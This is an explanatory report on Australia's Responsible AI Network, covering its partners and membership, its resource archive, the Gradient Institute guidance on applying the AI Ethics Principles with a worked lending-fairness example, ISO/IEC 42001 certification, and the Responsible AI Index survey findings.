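# The Responsible AI Network of Australia's National AI Centre

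## How the network began, who belongs to it and how it works

The Responsible AI Network (RAIN) is an Australian Government program that gives companies free guidance on responsible AI, which means building and using artificial intelligence so that it is safe, fair, transparent and accountable to the people it affects. The National AI Centre runs the network with ten partner organisations, including industry associations, research institutes and the national standards body. The network has no power to enforce its advice. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched the network in Sydney on 16 March 2023. The centre was part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, at the time of the launch and moved to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Industry Department) on 1 July 2024.

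### The National AI Centre and its backers

The National AI Centre began inside Data61, the digital research arm of the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO). The government announced the centre shortly before the 2021 federal budget, and it opened in early 2022, as Brookes reported in *Google made founding partner of CSIRO's National AI Centre*. Its first director, Stela Solar, came from Microsoft, where she had worked on AI sales and strategy. The centre's job was to get companies to adopt AI. In *Doing AI well*, the transcript of a talk, Solar (2024) noted that CSIRO had many AI researchers but the centre had none, and that the centre's staff spent their days with commercial organisations.

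Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they cover different sets of programs. FST Media, a trade publication, reported A$53.8 million over four years for the centre and four "AI and Digital Capability Centres". InnovationAus, a technology news site, reported A$44.79 million over four years to CSIRO for the centre and for graduate and university programs. The centre's own share was smaller than either sum. According to InnovationAus, the centre's early targets for around 2024 were to double the use of AI by Australian businesses, lift the population's AI skills above the global average, and move Australia from 11th to eighth on a Stanford University index of national AI activity.

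The centre received private money from "foundation partners", who paid $250,000 a year and helped create its frameworks, tools and advice for executives. Google was the first, in early 2022, followed by the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy think tank. CSIRO's *Privacy Policy for collaboration with NAIC* described the centre as jointly funded by CSIRO, the Industry Department and Google, and allowed foundation partners to sit on the panel that reviewed outside proposals for joint projects. A company that sells AI was therefore helping to fund the public body that advises other companies on how to use it. The fee was small compared with the federal funding, and there is no sign that it gave Google control over the network's guidance.

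### From principles to practice

Australian companies already had a statement of what responsible AI should look like. In 2019 the government published eight AI Ethics Principles, which the centre later summarised along these lines:

- **Human, societal and environmental wellbeing:** AI systems should do good for people, for society at large and for the natural world.
- **Human-centred values:** they should respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
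- **Fairness:** they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- **Privacy protection and security:** they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
- **Reliability and safety:** they should work as intended.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an AI system is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
- **Contestability:** people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it.
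- **Accountability:** identifiable people should answer for each phase of a system's life, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The principles are voluntary. Information Age's *CSIRO creates Responsible AI Network* contrasted them with those of New South Wales, which that state's agencies must apply to any project with an AI component. The voluntary principles are also very general. For example, a bank can learn from the fairness principle that its loan model should not discriminate unfairly, but not which test to run, how large a gap between groups is too large, or who should check.

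Between June and October 2022 the centre's staff toured the country and held round tables with 135 organisations from industry, universities, government and the community. According to the National AI Centre's *Listening tour* (2024), few participants knew of the principles, and many said there was plenty of discussion of ethics but too few concrete tools and methods. They wanted to know which regulations applied to them and who was liable when an AI service went wrong. Some had adopted good practices themselves but could not see or influence what their suppliers did. The centre's responses included a plan for a Responsible AI Network, a "central gateway" where businesses could learn responsible practices and find selected tools.

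### The launch

Husic opened the network at the centre's AI Leadership Summit, a day of panels and workshops. In the launch release from CSIRO (2023), Solar said that hundreds of organisations had told the centre that data quality, privacy and security were among their main obstacles to adopting AI, and that many had trouble navigating international standards. The network was meant to ease these difficulties.

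Solar expected the trouble with standards to get worse. She told Brookes, in *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*, that a "wave of standards" was coming from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and would take the commercial sector by surprise. Standards Australia's *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry* reports that 17 AI standards had already been published and 26 more were in preparation. Such standards are usually voluntary, but a large customer can demand that its suppliers meet them. In an article for SmartCompany, a business news site, Solar warned that firms slow to adapt might be pushed out of national and international supply chains. She was most worried about small firms, which seldom have their own data scientists or a budget for consultants.

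Solar also made a commercial case, saying that no country had yet worked out responsible AI and that Australia could turn it into a competitive advantage. The network would start with guidance, but she told Brookes that it might eventually develop something more structured, such as a voluntary code.

### The knowledge partners

Organisations called "knowledge partners" supply the network's expertise. There were nine at the launch, and the National AI Centre's page on the network describes what each one contributes.

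Three of the network's members are industry associations. The Australian Industry Group represents employers in traditional and newer industries, while the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) and the Tech Council of Australia represent the technology sector. Their main contribution is that they can get guidance to their own member companies.

Another three do research. Data61 contributes tools and advice from its responsible AI researchers. The Gradient Institute, an independent non-profit, works to build ethics, accountability and transparency into AI systems. The Human Technology Institute, at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), contributes work on AI skills, tools and policy.

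The Ethics Centre brings experience in ethical leadership and public debate. CEDA, already a foundation partner, promotes AI for economic development and argues for its responsible use. Standards Australia, the national standards body, helps businesses of all sizes use the AI standards it takes part in writing.

At least one partner thought guidance would not be enough. In UTS's *HTI joins Responsible AI Network as knowledge partner*, the Human Technology Institute welcomed the network as practical help for companies and called on regulators to keep the law on AI clear, up to date and vigorously enforced. Nicholas Davis, the institute's co-director, said at the launch that the time for developing ethics principles had passed and that organisations now needed strategies and tools.

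All nine founders are still on the centre's list. The only addition is the Governance Institute of Australia, a professional association for people who work in governance and risk management. It contributes knowledge of corporate governance and accountability. The centre doesn't say when the institute joined, but the two were working together by September 2024, when they published a white paper on AI governance. The paper drew on three round tables of specialists and matched governance advice to the ten guardrails of the government's new Voluntary AI Safety Standard, according to the Governance Institute of Australia's *New report delivers expert governance advice for Australian businesses* (2024).

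### Who was left out

On the eve of the launch, Brookes pointed out that the network included no consumer or worker groups. Brookes also reported the explanation that the network would focus on businesses at first and was looking for more partners.

It is reasonable for a program that teaches companies to use AI to start with companies. The absence of unions and consumer bodies still matters, because most of the eight principles protect people outside the firm's management, such as customers whose loan applications a model rejects and employees whose shifts a system sets. A union or consumer body would know which harms its members encounter and whether a complaints process works in practice. The Ethics Centre and the Human Technology Institute take an interest in such people but do not represent them. The National AI Centre's later advice to companies also supports including these groups,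 since the last of the ten guardrails in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard is to engage stakeholders and evaluate their needs.

The Governance Institute's members are governance and risk professionals, and the list still has no union or consumer organisation despite the search for more partners.

### Members and the AI Adopt centres

Companies that want to use the guidance join as members. Brookes reported that members would form a "community of practice", in which they learn from one another, and that the network's material should bring them to a "base level" of responsible AI. In *Responsible AI Network and the DIA's Practice Note*, the Design Institute of Australia, a professional body for designers, passed the invitation on to design studios.

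People could join the network in a minute or two by ticking "yes" when they signed up for the centre's newsletter, on the subscription page that accompanied CSIRO's *National Artificial Intelligence Centre*. The form asked for their name, email address and organisation, along with the organisation's size, its line of work and how far it had got with AI, on a scale from "exploring" to using AI to transform the business. Applicants had to accept CSIRO's privacy and legal terms. The form mentioned no fee and did not require applicants to pledge to follow the AI Ethics Principles or to report on anything. A company could therefore join without changing how it used AI, so membership is not evidence of good practice.

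The word "member" was used loosely. A photograph from the launch in Donnellan (2023), *National AI Centre's Artificial Intelligence Leadership Summit*, shows CEDA's chief executive holding a sign with the words "Member of the Responsible AI Network", although CEDA was a knowledge partner.

It is unclear how many companies joined. CSIRO's launch release has no membership target, and the centre's page on the network has no member count and no longer mentions joining. The centre was still inviting members in June 2025, when Worrall (2025), its responsible AI lead, ended a slide presentation by asking the audience to join the network and its community of practice. The sign-up form collected enough detail to break down membership by size and sector, which would show whether the small firms Solar was worried about ever joined.

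The AI Adopt centres are a separate program with its own money. In mid-2024 Husic announced four of them, to give small and medium-sized businesses free training in using AI safely. According to How, in *AI adoption centres finally unveiled*, they shared $16.3 million in grants:

- Digital Transformation Australia, with the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing Hub, received $5 million to work with manufacturers.
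- Redgrid, an energy technology company, received $4.2 million to work with regional businesses in farming, forestry, fisheries and renewable energy.
- Boab AI, an investment firm, and the Cremorne Digital Hub received just under $4 million for fields that include medical science and agriculture.
- elevenM, a privacy and cybersecurity consultancy, received $3.1 million, partly to build a software tool that guides a small firm from the first idea for an AI system through to monitoring it in use.

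The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Four new centres help Australian businesses adopt AI* said that the four AI Adopt centres would "participate in the Responsible AI Network". Neither the department nor How explained what participating would involve. The network offers small businesses reading material and webinars, while an AI Adopt centre can offer them one-on-one advice from a specialist.

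### The pillars and the resource archive

The network sorts its guidance into subjects it calls pillars. It launched with six (law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology), and the centre later added design. CSIRO's archive of the network's resources, most of them from around 2023, follows this order. The table lists one resource from each pillar.

| Pillar | Resource | Who produced it | What a company could do with it |
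|---|---|---|---|
| Law | *Navigating AI* | AIIA and the consultancy KPMG | Brief the people who write its AI policy on regulation in Australia and abroad |
| Standards | ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Set up a system for managing all of its AI |
| Principles | *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* | Gradient Institute and the centre | Choose practices, such as impact assessments and pilot studies, and assign them to roles |
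| Governance | Position statement on generative AI | eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator | Plan safety measures for every stage of a product's life |
| Leadership | *Prioritising People and Planet as the Metrics for Responsible AI* | Standards arm of the engineering association IEEE | Choose measures of success that include effects on people and the environment |
| Technology | *Responsible Technology Review Template* | The software company Atlassian, with advice from the Human Technology Institute | Check a planned system for unintended bias and harmful side effects |
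| Design | *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* | Data61 | Pick from more than 60 reusable solutions to common problems in building AI |

Some of the resources take a company much more work to apply than others. Atlassian's template is a document that a product team can fill in, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the whole organisation. Some entries are hardly guidance. For example, the leadership pillar includes a report by Microsoft and the Tech Council on how many billions generative AI could add to the Australian economy, which is an argument for adopting AI and has little to do with adopting it responsibly.

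The centre commissioned or helped to make only three of the archive's 18 entries: the Gradient Institute report, a survey of Australia's AI industry and a short video on human-centred design. Knowledge partners contributed to about six more. The remaining nine came from outside the network, from companies and from bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the World Economic Forum and the IEEE. The company entries include Google's *People + AI Guidebook* and a second entry from Microsoft, a toolkit for designing how people interact with AI.

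This was a sensible approach for a centre without researchers, and finding the useful documents among hundreds is helpful to a small firm. The approach also meant that companies following the archive often read advice from businesses selling AI products. The archive names its authors, so readers could allow for that, but it does not rank the resources or report whether anyone had tested them in Australian companies.

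The network also held a free 60-minute live webinar with Standards Australia, where a panel that included the chair of Australia's AI standards committee took questions from the audience. CSIRO's *Introduction to Standards for AI* is a recording of it. In her 2024 talk, Solar's first advice to companies was to write a policy on generative AI, because 30 to 40 per cent of employees were already using it and 68 per cent of those weren't telling anyone.

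The centre's current page on the network lists ten resources, fewer than before, and no longer sorts them by pillar. Nearly all of them come from the centre, its partners or Fifth Quadrant, the research firm behind the Responsible AI Index, a survey of Australian practice. The list no longer includes anything from Microsoft or Google. Its newest items date from late 2025.

That page is on the website of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In May 2026 the government opened AI.gov.au as its main site for AI guidance. The department's list of what moved there includes the centre's event calendar and its directory of AI businesses, but not the network. In the launch post, *A new front door for AI in Australia*, the centre's current executive director thanked a consortium from the AI Adopt program but did not mention the network (Hickin, 2026). On AI.gov.au, the National AI Centre's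 description of its work includes the AI Adopt centres but leaves out the network, as does the department's page about the centre as it stood in September 2026. There is no announcement on any of these pages that the network has closed.

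## The Gradient Institute report and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard

Businesses that met the National AI Centre on its 2022 tour had asked for concrete tools and methods. The network's first substantial response was a report on how to put the eight AI Ethics Principles into practice, which the centre and the Gradient Institute released on 22 June 2023. CSIRO (2023) called it the network's "first major publication". The report mostly covers practices for individual AI systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages all of its AI. The network promoted the standard in a webinar with Standards Australia.

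### The 26 practices

*Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, 2023) proposes 26 practices, three or four for each principle. For each practice, the report explains how it serves the principle, who should carry it out and when, which tools are available, and where the tools fall short. The Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* describes the report as a bridge from principles to implementation.

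| Principle | Practices |
|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Elicit potential impacts; assess impacts; set ethical objectives |
| Human-centred values | Design for human autonomy; achieve outcomes ethically; incorporate diversity |
| Fairness | Decide what fairness means in context; measure it; mitigate unfair impacts |
| Privacy and security | Consult experts; guard against attacks; minimise personal information; consider privacy-preserving models |
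| Reliability and safety | Curate datasets; run pilot studies; monitor continuously |
| Transparency and explainability | Make disclosures; enable external scrutiny; offer explanations |
| Contestability | Understand obligations; have humans review contested decisions; support affected people |
| Accountability | Raise awareness; establish roles; commission independent audits; create positive incentives |

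Reid and colleagues assign each practice to one or more of three roles. The "system owner" sets a system's objectives and ensures the system meets them, a job that is mainly business rather than technical. The development team designs and builds the system. Senior directors set the organisation's strategy, policies and incentives. For example, the development team alone is responsible for guarding against attacks, and only senior directors can change how the organisation rewards its staff. The system owner is involved in 21 of the 26 practices, and senior directors are involved in nine.

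The report also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A model makes predictions, such as how likely a customer is to accept an offer. A system includes the model and the rules, software and people that turn its predictions into actions, such as choosing an offer and sending it by text message. Predictions affect people only when someone or something acts on them. A bank could use the same credit model with a strict or lenient cut-off and refuse very different numbers of people, so testing the model alone would not show whether the bank's lending was fair.

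Reid and colleagues expected many of their readers to buy AI from vendors, and warned that buyers are still responsible for how a system operates. A buyer needs to know about the system's algorithms, data and objectives, and ideally should help to specify them, which is a lot to ask of a small firm. They explain that a buyer can do little about unfairness once the vendor has settled the model's design and training data. The buyer may still be able to adjust the final decisions, but only if the model provides confidence scores. The best time to ask for changes is therefore before signing the contract.

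### A worked example: choosing a lending model

Suppose a lender wants to use AI to decide on personal loan applications. The lender and all the figures below are invented, but the steps come from the report.

The system owner starts by identifying the system's possible impacts, preferably before the system is designed. One method is a workshop with lawyers, credit specialists and representatives of the people affected. They can fill in an "ethical matrix", a table that sets groups such as applicants and loan officers against concerns such as wrongful refusal, unaffordable debt and loss of privacy. At this stage they try to find as many possible effects as they can, and they rank them later.

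Next, the owner and the development team assess the size and likelihood of each effect. An ordinary accuracy score counts all errors equally, but refusing a reliable borrower and lending to someone who can't repay do different kinds of harm to different people. Reid and colleagues also advise comparing the system with a realistic alternative, such as the decisions that loan officers make now, rather than with a perfect system. The assessment is valid only for this use, so the lender would need another one before using the same model to set credit card limits.

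The lender then has to decide what it means by fairness. It could check whether two groups of applicants have the same approval rate, a measure called demographic parity, or whether the system makes errors at the same rate for both groups, a measure called equalised odds. These measures can conflict. If a larger share of one group would repay, a system that never made a mistake would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity.

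Some tools ask a series of questions and then suggest a measure, but Reid and colleagues caution that they can make the choice look more clear-cut than it is. One such tool, the Fairness Compass, directs users to demographic parity when they have no trusted record of correct decisions, because the data supports no other measure.

Say that this lender chooses the gap in approval rates. Hiding applicants' gender from the model might seem an obvious way to close the gap, but the report calls this false security and says it may even make matters worse. The developers can instead alter the training data, train the model to be fair as well as accurate, or adjust its decisions afterwards. They try these methods and end up with three candidates:

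| Invented model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15 points | **88.5** | 82.5 | 60 |
| B | 88% | 6 points | 87.4 | **85** | 76 |
| C | 84% | 2 points | 83.8 | 83 | **80** |

A gap of 15 points could mean that the lender approves 70 of every 100 applicants in one group and 55 in the other. Narrowing the gap leads to more wrong decisions. In 1,000 applications, model A makes 100, B makes 120 and C makes 160.

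The report's simplest method for balancing such objectives is to turn one of them into a limit. The lender sets the largest gap it will accept and chooses the most accurate model within that limit. A limit of 10 points rules out A and selects B, while a limit of 5 points leaves only C. The drawback is that the method ignores how far a model's gap falls below the limit. With a limit of 10 points, the lender would choose a fourth model with 89% accuracy and a gap of 9.9 points over B.

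The other method, "scalarization", combines the objectives into one score by putting a price on the gap:

score = accuracy − w × gap

Here w is how many points of accuracy the lender would give up to narrow the gap by one point. The table shows the winning score for each value of w in bold: A wins at 0.1, B at 0.5 and C at 2. A wins whenever w is below about 0.22, B wins from there up to 1, and C wins above 1.

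Neither method determines what the cap or the price should be. Reid and colleagues treat this as an ethical judgement for the system owner to make after the developers have identified and explained the trade-offs. They add that naming a price is often at least as hard as choosing between the options directly. The owner of the lender's system might find it easier to consider that moving from A to B lowers accuracy by two points and narrows the gap by nine, while moving from B to C lowers accuracy by four points and narrows the gap by four. Even then, the order in which people see the options can affect what they choose.

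After choosing, the lender would record its reasons, run a pilot with safeguards for the applicants in it, and monitor the gap once the system was in full use. A human reviewer would decide any refusal that an applicant contested.

### The limits of the measures and what has changed since

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that fairness measures miss a lot. Most compare averages between groups, so two applicants with almost identical finances could get different answers even if the groups' approval rates matched. Standard measures also seldom account for long-term effects. For example, if a lender lowers its cut-off for a disadvantaged group, more people in that group may get loans they can't repay and end up worse off.

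To compare groups, the lender also has to know who belongs to each, and collecting that information may create legal, privacy or reputational risks. Measures based on errors need a trusted record of the correct decisions. If past decisions were discriminatory, a system that copies them can look accurate. The lender cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Small groups may have too few applicants to support any conclusion.

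According to its conclusion, the report is meant to help small and medium-sized enterprises in particular, but only part of its contents suits them. A small lender could hold the workshop and arrange for a person to review complaints. But the leading fairness tools in the report are software libraries for data scientists, and nearly all the tools for explaining decisions are for developers. Reid and colleagues recommend the practices on their merits and do not measure what happened at companies that adopted them.

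They also expected the tools to become outdated quickly. In 2023 they listed ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, as still under development, and pointed readers to templates from the Canadian government, Microsoft and the AI Now Institute, a research group. ISO (2025) published the standard in May 2025. According to *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) from BSI, Britain's standards body, which also sells certification, the standard includes a classification of harms and benefits and a template for the assessment. A lender that starts today can therefore use an international template for the second step of the example.

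The report also needed supplementing on generative AI. It notes that ways of moderating generated text were still evolving, and most of its fairness guidance is for systems that sort cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". The network later ran a workshop with the Gradient Institute on how large language models work, how businesses use them and how to manage the risks. CSIRO still offers a recording of the workshop.

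### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards jointly. In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2023) define a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, along with the processes for achieving them. The standard has the same basic structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows one of these has less work to do to adopt it.

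The requirements follow a cycle known as Plan-Do-Check-Act. If the lender adopted the standard, it would work through these steps:

- **Plan:** It decides which parts of the business the system covers and what its own role is, such as developer or customer. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The lender also sets up ways to assess risks to the organisation and impacts on individuals and society, including from misuse it could foresee.
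- **Do:** It trains staff, carries out the assessments, deals with the risks it finds and documents the results.
- **Check:** It monitors how well the management system works, conducts internal audits and has its managers review the findings.
- **Act:** It corrects failures to meet the requirements, removes their causes and keeps improving the system.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives in an annex to the standard. A control is a measure for managing risk, such as a channel through which staff can report concerns about AI, a process for checking data quality, or an agreement on which responsibilities belong to a supplier. Such an agreement addresses the same problem as the Gradient Institute's warning about vendors. The lender doesn't have to adopt every control, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies its decision to include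 or leave out each one.

The standard leaves many decisions to the organisation. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a guide for privacy professionals, Davies calls it "light on detail" and notes that companies are free to decide what to monitor and measure. This flexibility allows a hospital and a bank to use the same document, but it also means the standard doesn't set a maximum approval gap for the lender. Unlike the network's own material, which is free, the 51-page standard costs 225 Swiss francs (ISO, 2023).

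### What a certificate covers

A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without seeking certification. To get a certificate, it hires an outside body to audit it in two stages. Auditors generally review documents and readiness in the first stage, then check in the second whether the company does what its documents describe. How long this takes depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the management system, according to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

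Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter "surveillance" audit each year. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained its certificate in November 2024 for four AI services and passed its first surveillance audit a year later.

The scope of a certificate can be narrow. The AIQI Consortium says that a single department can count as the organisation, and that a new business may be able to get certified before it is fully operational if it can show that it has the right policies and procedures. Customers therefore need to check what a certificate covers. One issued to the Danish company Auditdata (2026) applies to its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. The certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

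That restriction reflects what the auditors examine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) also distinguishes checking a management system from evaluating the AI it governs.

In the invented example, an auditor would check whether the lender had assessed the impact on applicants, made someone responsible for the decision and followed up on problems. The auditor would not decide whether a six-point gap was fair. The lender could be certified whether it chose A, B or C, as long as it had followed its own process and met the standard's requirements. The process is still useful, because a lender that has to look for impacts and report them to its managers is more likely to notice a 15-point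 gap.

To find out how the lending system itself performs, the lender would need an independent audit like the one Reid and colleagues recommend under accountability. The auditor would examine the system's data, test how it produces its outputs and compare the results with the system's purpose. ISO/IEC 42005 would help the lender assess the individual system, but companies cannot be certified against it, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes.

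Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not mean that an organisation complies with the law. Promotional material in Australia did not make this clear. CSIRO's description of the network's webinar on the standard said it would ensure that AI operations were "competitive, compliant, and responsible". At a separate event, reported in Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event*, attendees heard that the European Union's AI Act requires companies with high-risk AI to follow standards like this one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* contradicts this. It says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why the Commission requested a new standard.

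### From workshops to certificates in Australia

The network began teaching companies about AI standards with an introductory workshop, held with Standards Australia on 23 May 2023, about seven months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. Later sessions covered AI terminology and the life cycle of an AI system, responsible and inclusive AI, and the use of data. In the webinar on ISO/IEC 42001, four specialists, including the chair of Australia's AI standards committee, explained what the standard was and why a company might adopt it.

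On 16 February 2024, Standards Australia (2024) adopted the standard as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Keeping the international number usually indicates an identical adoption, so Australian companies work to the same text as companies elsewhere. Standards Australia predicted that the standard would be the key one for AI governance in the country. It also created an online course with the Australian National University, which Standards Australia's *Artificial Intelligence* lists separately from its partnership with the centre.

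KPMG Australia set up a team to seek certification the same month. In October 2024 it became the first organisation in the world that BSI certified to the standard (BSI, 2024). The auditors looked at how the firm approached AI, from governance to project management and everyday work. BSI did not yet have accreditation, an outside check on a certifying body's competence, for this work. BSI (2024) announced that it had received accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council on 9 December, almost eight weeks after the KPMG announcement.

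The Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand (JASANZ) later accredited Intertek SAI Global as its first certifying body for the standard, according to the JASANZ page *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation*. Intertek (2025) announced the accreditation on 30 July 2025. That month ISO (2025) also published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. By 10 September 2026 JASANZ had accredited four certifying bodies, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

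There appears to be no public count of certified Australian organisations. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide figures for 16 management standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The number of accredited certifiers is a poor guide to the number of certified organisations, since each certifier may have many clients or very few, and companies can use certifiers accredited overseas. In April 2026 BSI (2026) said that "only a small number of organizations" had been certified. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence of adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

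The Australian examples are unusual because both companies, like KPMG, sell advice, so a certificate also helps them win clients. BSI's April announcement was about Sekuro, a cybersecurity consultancy, and Lagonsin reports the certification of Revio, which advises clients on cybersecurity and AI risk. Revio's founder said the firm hadn't wanted to ask its clients to do something it hadn't done itself. These examples are weak evidence of whether a manufacturer or a small retailer would find certification worth the cost.

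There is also no evidence that the network led KPMG, Sekuro or Revio to seek certification. KPMG had co-written a resource in the network's archive, but BSI does not mention the network in its accounts of KPMG and Sekuro, and neither does Lagonsin in the article on Revio. At the Standards Australia event in 2024, an attendee asked what share of Australian businesses were ready to adopt the standard. The answer, based on anecdotal evidence, was that a low single-digit percentage had started to prepare, and that these were organisations likely to be affected by US and EU regulation.

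## What the Responsible AI Index measures and finds

The Responsible AI Index provides the broadest evidence of what Australian organisations do about responsible AI, as the few known certificates are a poor guide to what most of them do. The Index is a survey that scores organisations out of 100 on the practices they report. They averaged 43 in the latest edition, from August 2025. There appears to be no 2026 edition, since in September 2026 the survey's home page, Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), still presented the 2025 edition as the newest.

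Fifth Quadrant runs the survey and owns the Index with Catriona Wallace. Wallace came up with the concept and headed the consultancy Ethical AI Advisory when the Index began. The National AI Centre sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions, which measured a problem that the Centre's own programs are meant to reduce.

### Four editions and two ways of scoring

| Edition | Organisations | Sponsors | Average score | Share in the top band |
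|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 416 | IAG (insurance) and Telstra (telecommunications) | 62 | 8% |
| 2022, released in May 2023 | 439 | IAG and Transurban (toll roads) | 62 | 3% |
| 2024 | 413 | National AI Centre | 44 | 8% |
| 2025 | 418 | National AI Centre | 43 | 12% |

The drop from 62 to 44 does not mean that practice got worse, because Fifth Quadrant changed how it calculates the score in its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024). The firm warned that most of the data could not be tracked to previous years. The bands changed too. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Maturity Index 2022 Executive Summary*, a score of 50 put an organisation in "Initiating", the second-lowest of four bands, but since 2024 the same score has put it in "Implementing", the second-highest.

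The 2025 edition kept the new method but expanded the list of practices from 38 to 45 to match the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Only the last two editions are comparable, though they don't cover exactly the same practices.

### How the score works

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy, such as chief information officers, in organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. Respondents came from an online panel and answered a 15-minute questionnaire between 2 April and 5 May 2025.

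The questionnaire lists the 45 practices under five dimensions. An organisation earns two points for each practice it has in place, one for each it plans, and none for the rest. Fifth Quadrant then rescales each dimension's score to a maximum of 20, so that all five count equally. The table shows the calculation for an invented company.

| Dimension | Practices listed | In place | Planned | Points | Rescaled to 20 |
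|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and oversight | 13 | 5 | 4 | 14 of 26 | 10.8 |
| Safety and resilience | 11 | 4 | 3 | 11 of 22 | 10.0 |
| Fairness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 of 14 | 7.1 |
| Transparency | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 of 16 | 12.5 |
| Explainability and contestability | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 of 12 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **45** | **17** | **12** | | **50.4** |

The company scores 50.4 points, just above the 50 needed for the Implementing band. Without the 13 points it gets for planned practices, it would score about 37.3 and fall into the band below, Developing. An organisation with nothing in place could score exactly 50 by planning all 45 practices.

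The rescaling also makes some practices worth more than others, because each practice earns more points in a dimension that has fewer of them. A practice adds 3.3 points in explainability and contestability, the smallest dimension, but 1.5 in accountability and oversight, the largest. A company therefore gains more than twice as many points for giving harmed customers a way to seek redress as for making someone clearly responsible for its AI. Fifth Quadrant does not argue that either practice matters more.

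### Scores in 2025

| Band | Score | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Average practices in place, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–24 | 16% | 17% | 4–5 |
| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 48% | 11–12 |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 28% | 23% | 18–19 |
| Leading | 70–100 | 8% | 12% | 32–33 |

The safest reading is that little changed in a year. With samples of about 400, a one-point fall in the average could easily be due to chance. The Leading band's growth from 33 organisations to 50 would be borderline evidence of a real change even if both samples had been random, and panel samples are not random.

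Larger organisations scored higher. The average was 40 for those with 20 to 99 employees, 41 for those with 100 to 249, 45 for those with 250 to 999, and 47 for those with 1,000 or more. The gap was wider by experience, with organisations that had used AI for at least four years averaging 54 and newer users 42. Fifth Quadrant concludes that experience "drives" responsible AI, but larger organisations also tend to have used AI for longer. Among AI users, 35% of the largest organisations had at least four years' experience, compared with 12% of the smallest. The published results don't separate the effect of experience from that of size.

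The industry figures are less reliable. Retail and hospitality came last in 2024, but retail was among the leaders a year later. About 50 organisations represented the sector each time, so the jump probably has more to do with which ones responded than with changes among retailers.

The most common practice, at 49% of organisations, was comprehensively documenting how an AI system was developed. Only 25% had clearly assigned accountability for the responsible use of AI. The least common practice, at 21%, was checking a vendor's claims about the performance of an AI model whose workings the buyer could not fully see, even though 67% of organisations used AI from outside vendors. Few buyers seem to have acted on the Gradient Institute's warning about vendors.

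### The gap between confidence and practice

Respondents also rated their organisation's performance in 13 areas. For human control over AI systems, 58% gave their organisation at least 8 out of 10, but only 23% had specific oversight measures for systems that learn or act autonomously. This gap of 35 percentage points was the widest Fifth Quadrant found.

The size of the gap depends partly on which practice Fifth Quadrant compared with each confidence rating. The rating for human control covered intervention in general, and comparing it with the 37% of organisations that had a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions shrinks the gap to 21 points. For record-keeping, a closer match would widen the gap. Fifth Quadrant compared the 52% who were confident with the 49% who documented development, a gap of 3 points. Only 32% kept structured records of how they used AI, which is closer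 to what the rating covered and would make the gap 20 points. Confidence was still higher than practice in all 13 comparisons, so the general finding does not depend on one choice of practice.

The network's publicity relied on older figures that showed a wider gap. In June 2023, CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI* stated that 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly, while less than 24% had measures in place to ensure it. Fifth Quadrant (2023) had presented the figures in much the same way. But both are averages across the eight AI Ethics Principles. On average, 82% of respondents agreed that their organisation followed a given principle, and 24% had taken the action that the researchers paired with it.

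A company that skipped one action may have taken another, so three-quarters of businesses had not necessarily done nothing. Some of the pairs were also only loosely related. The researchers matched compliance with privacy and security rules to hiring technical consultants, which a bank with its own experts might never need to do.

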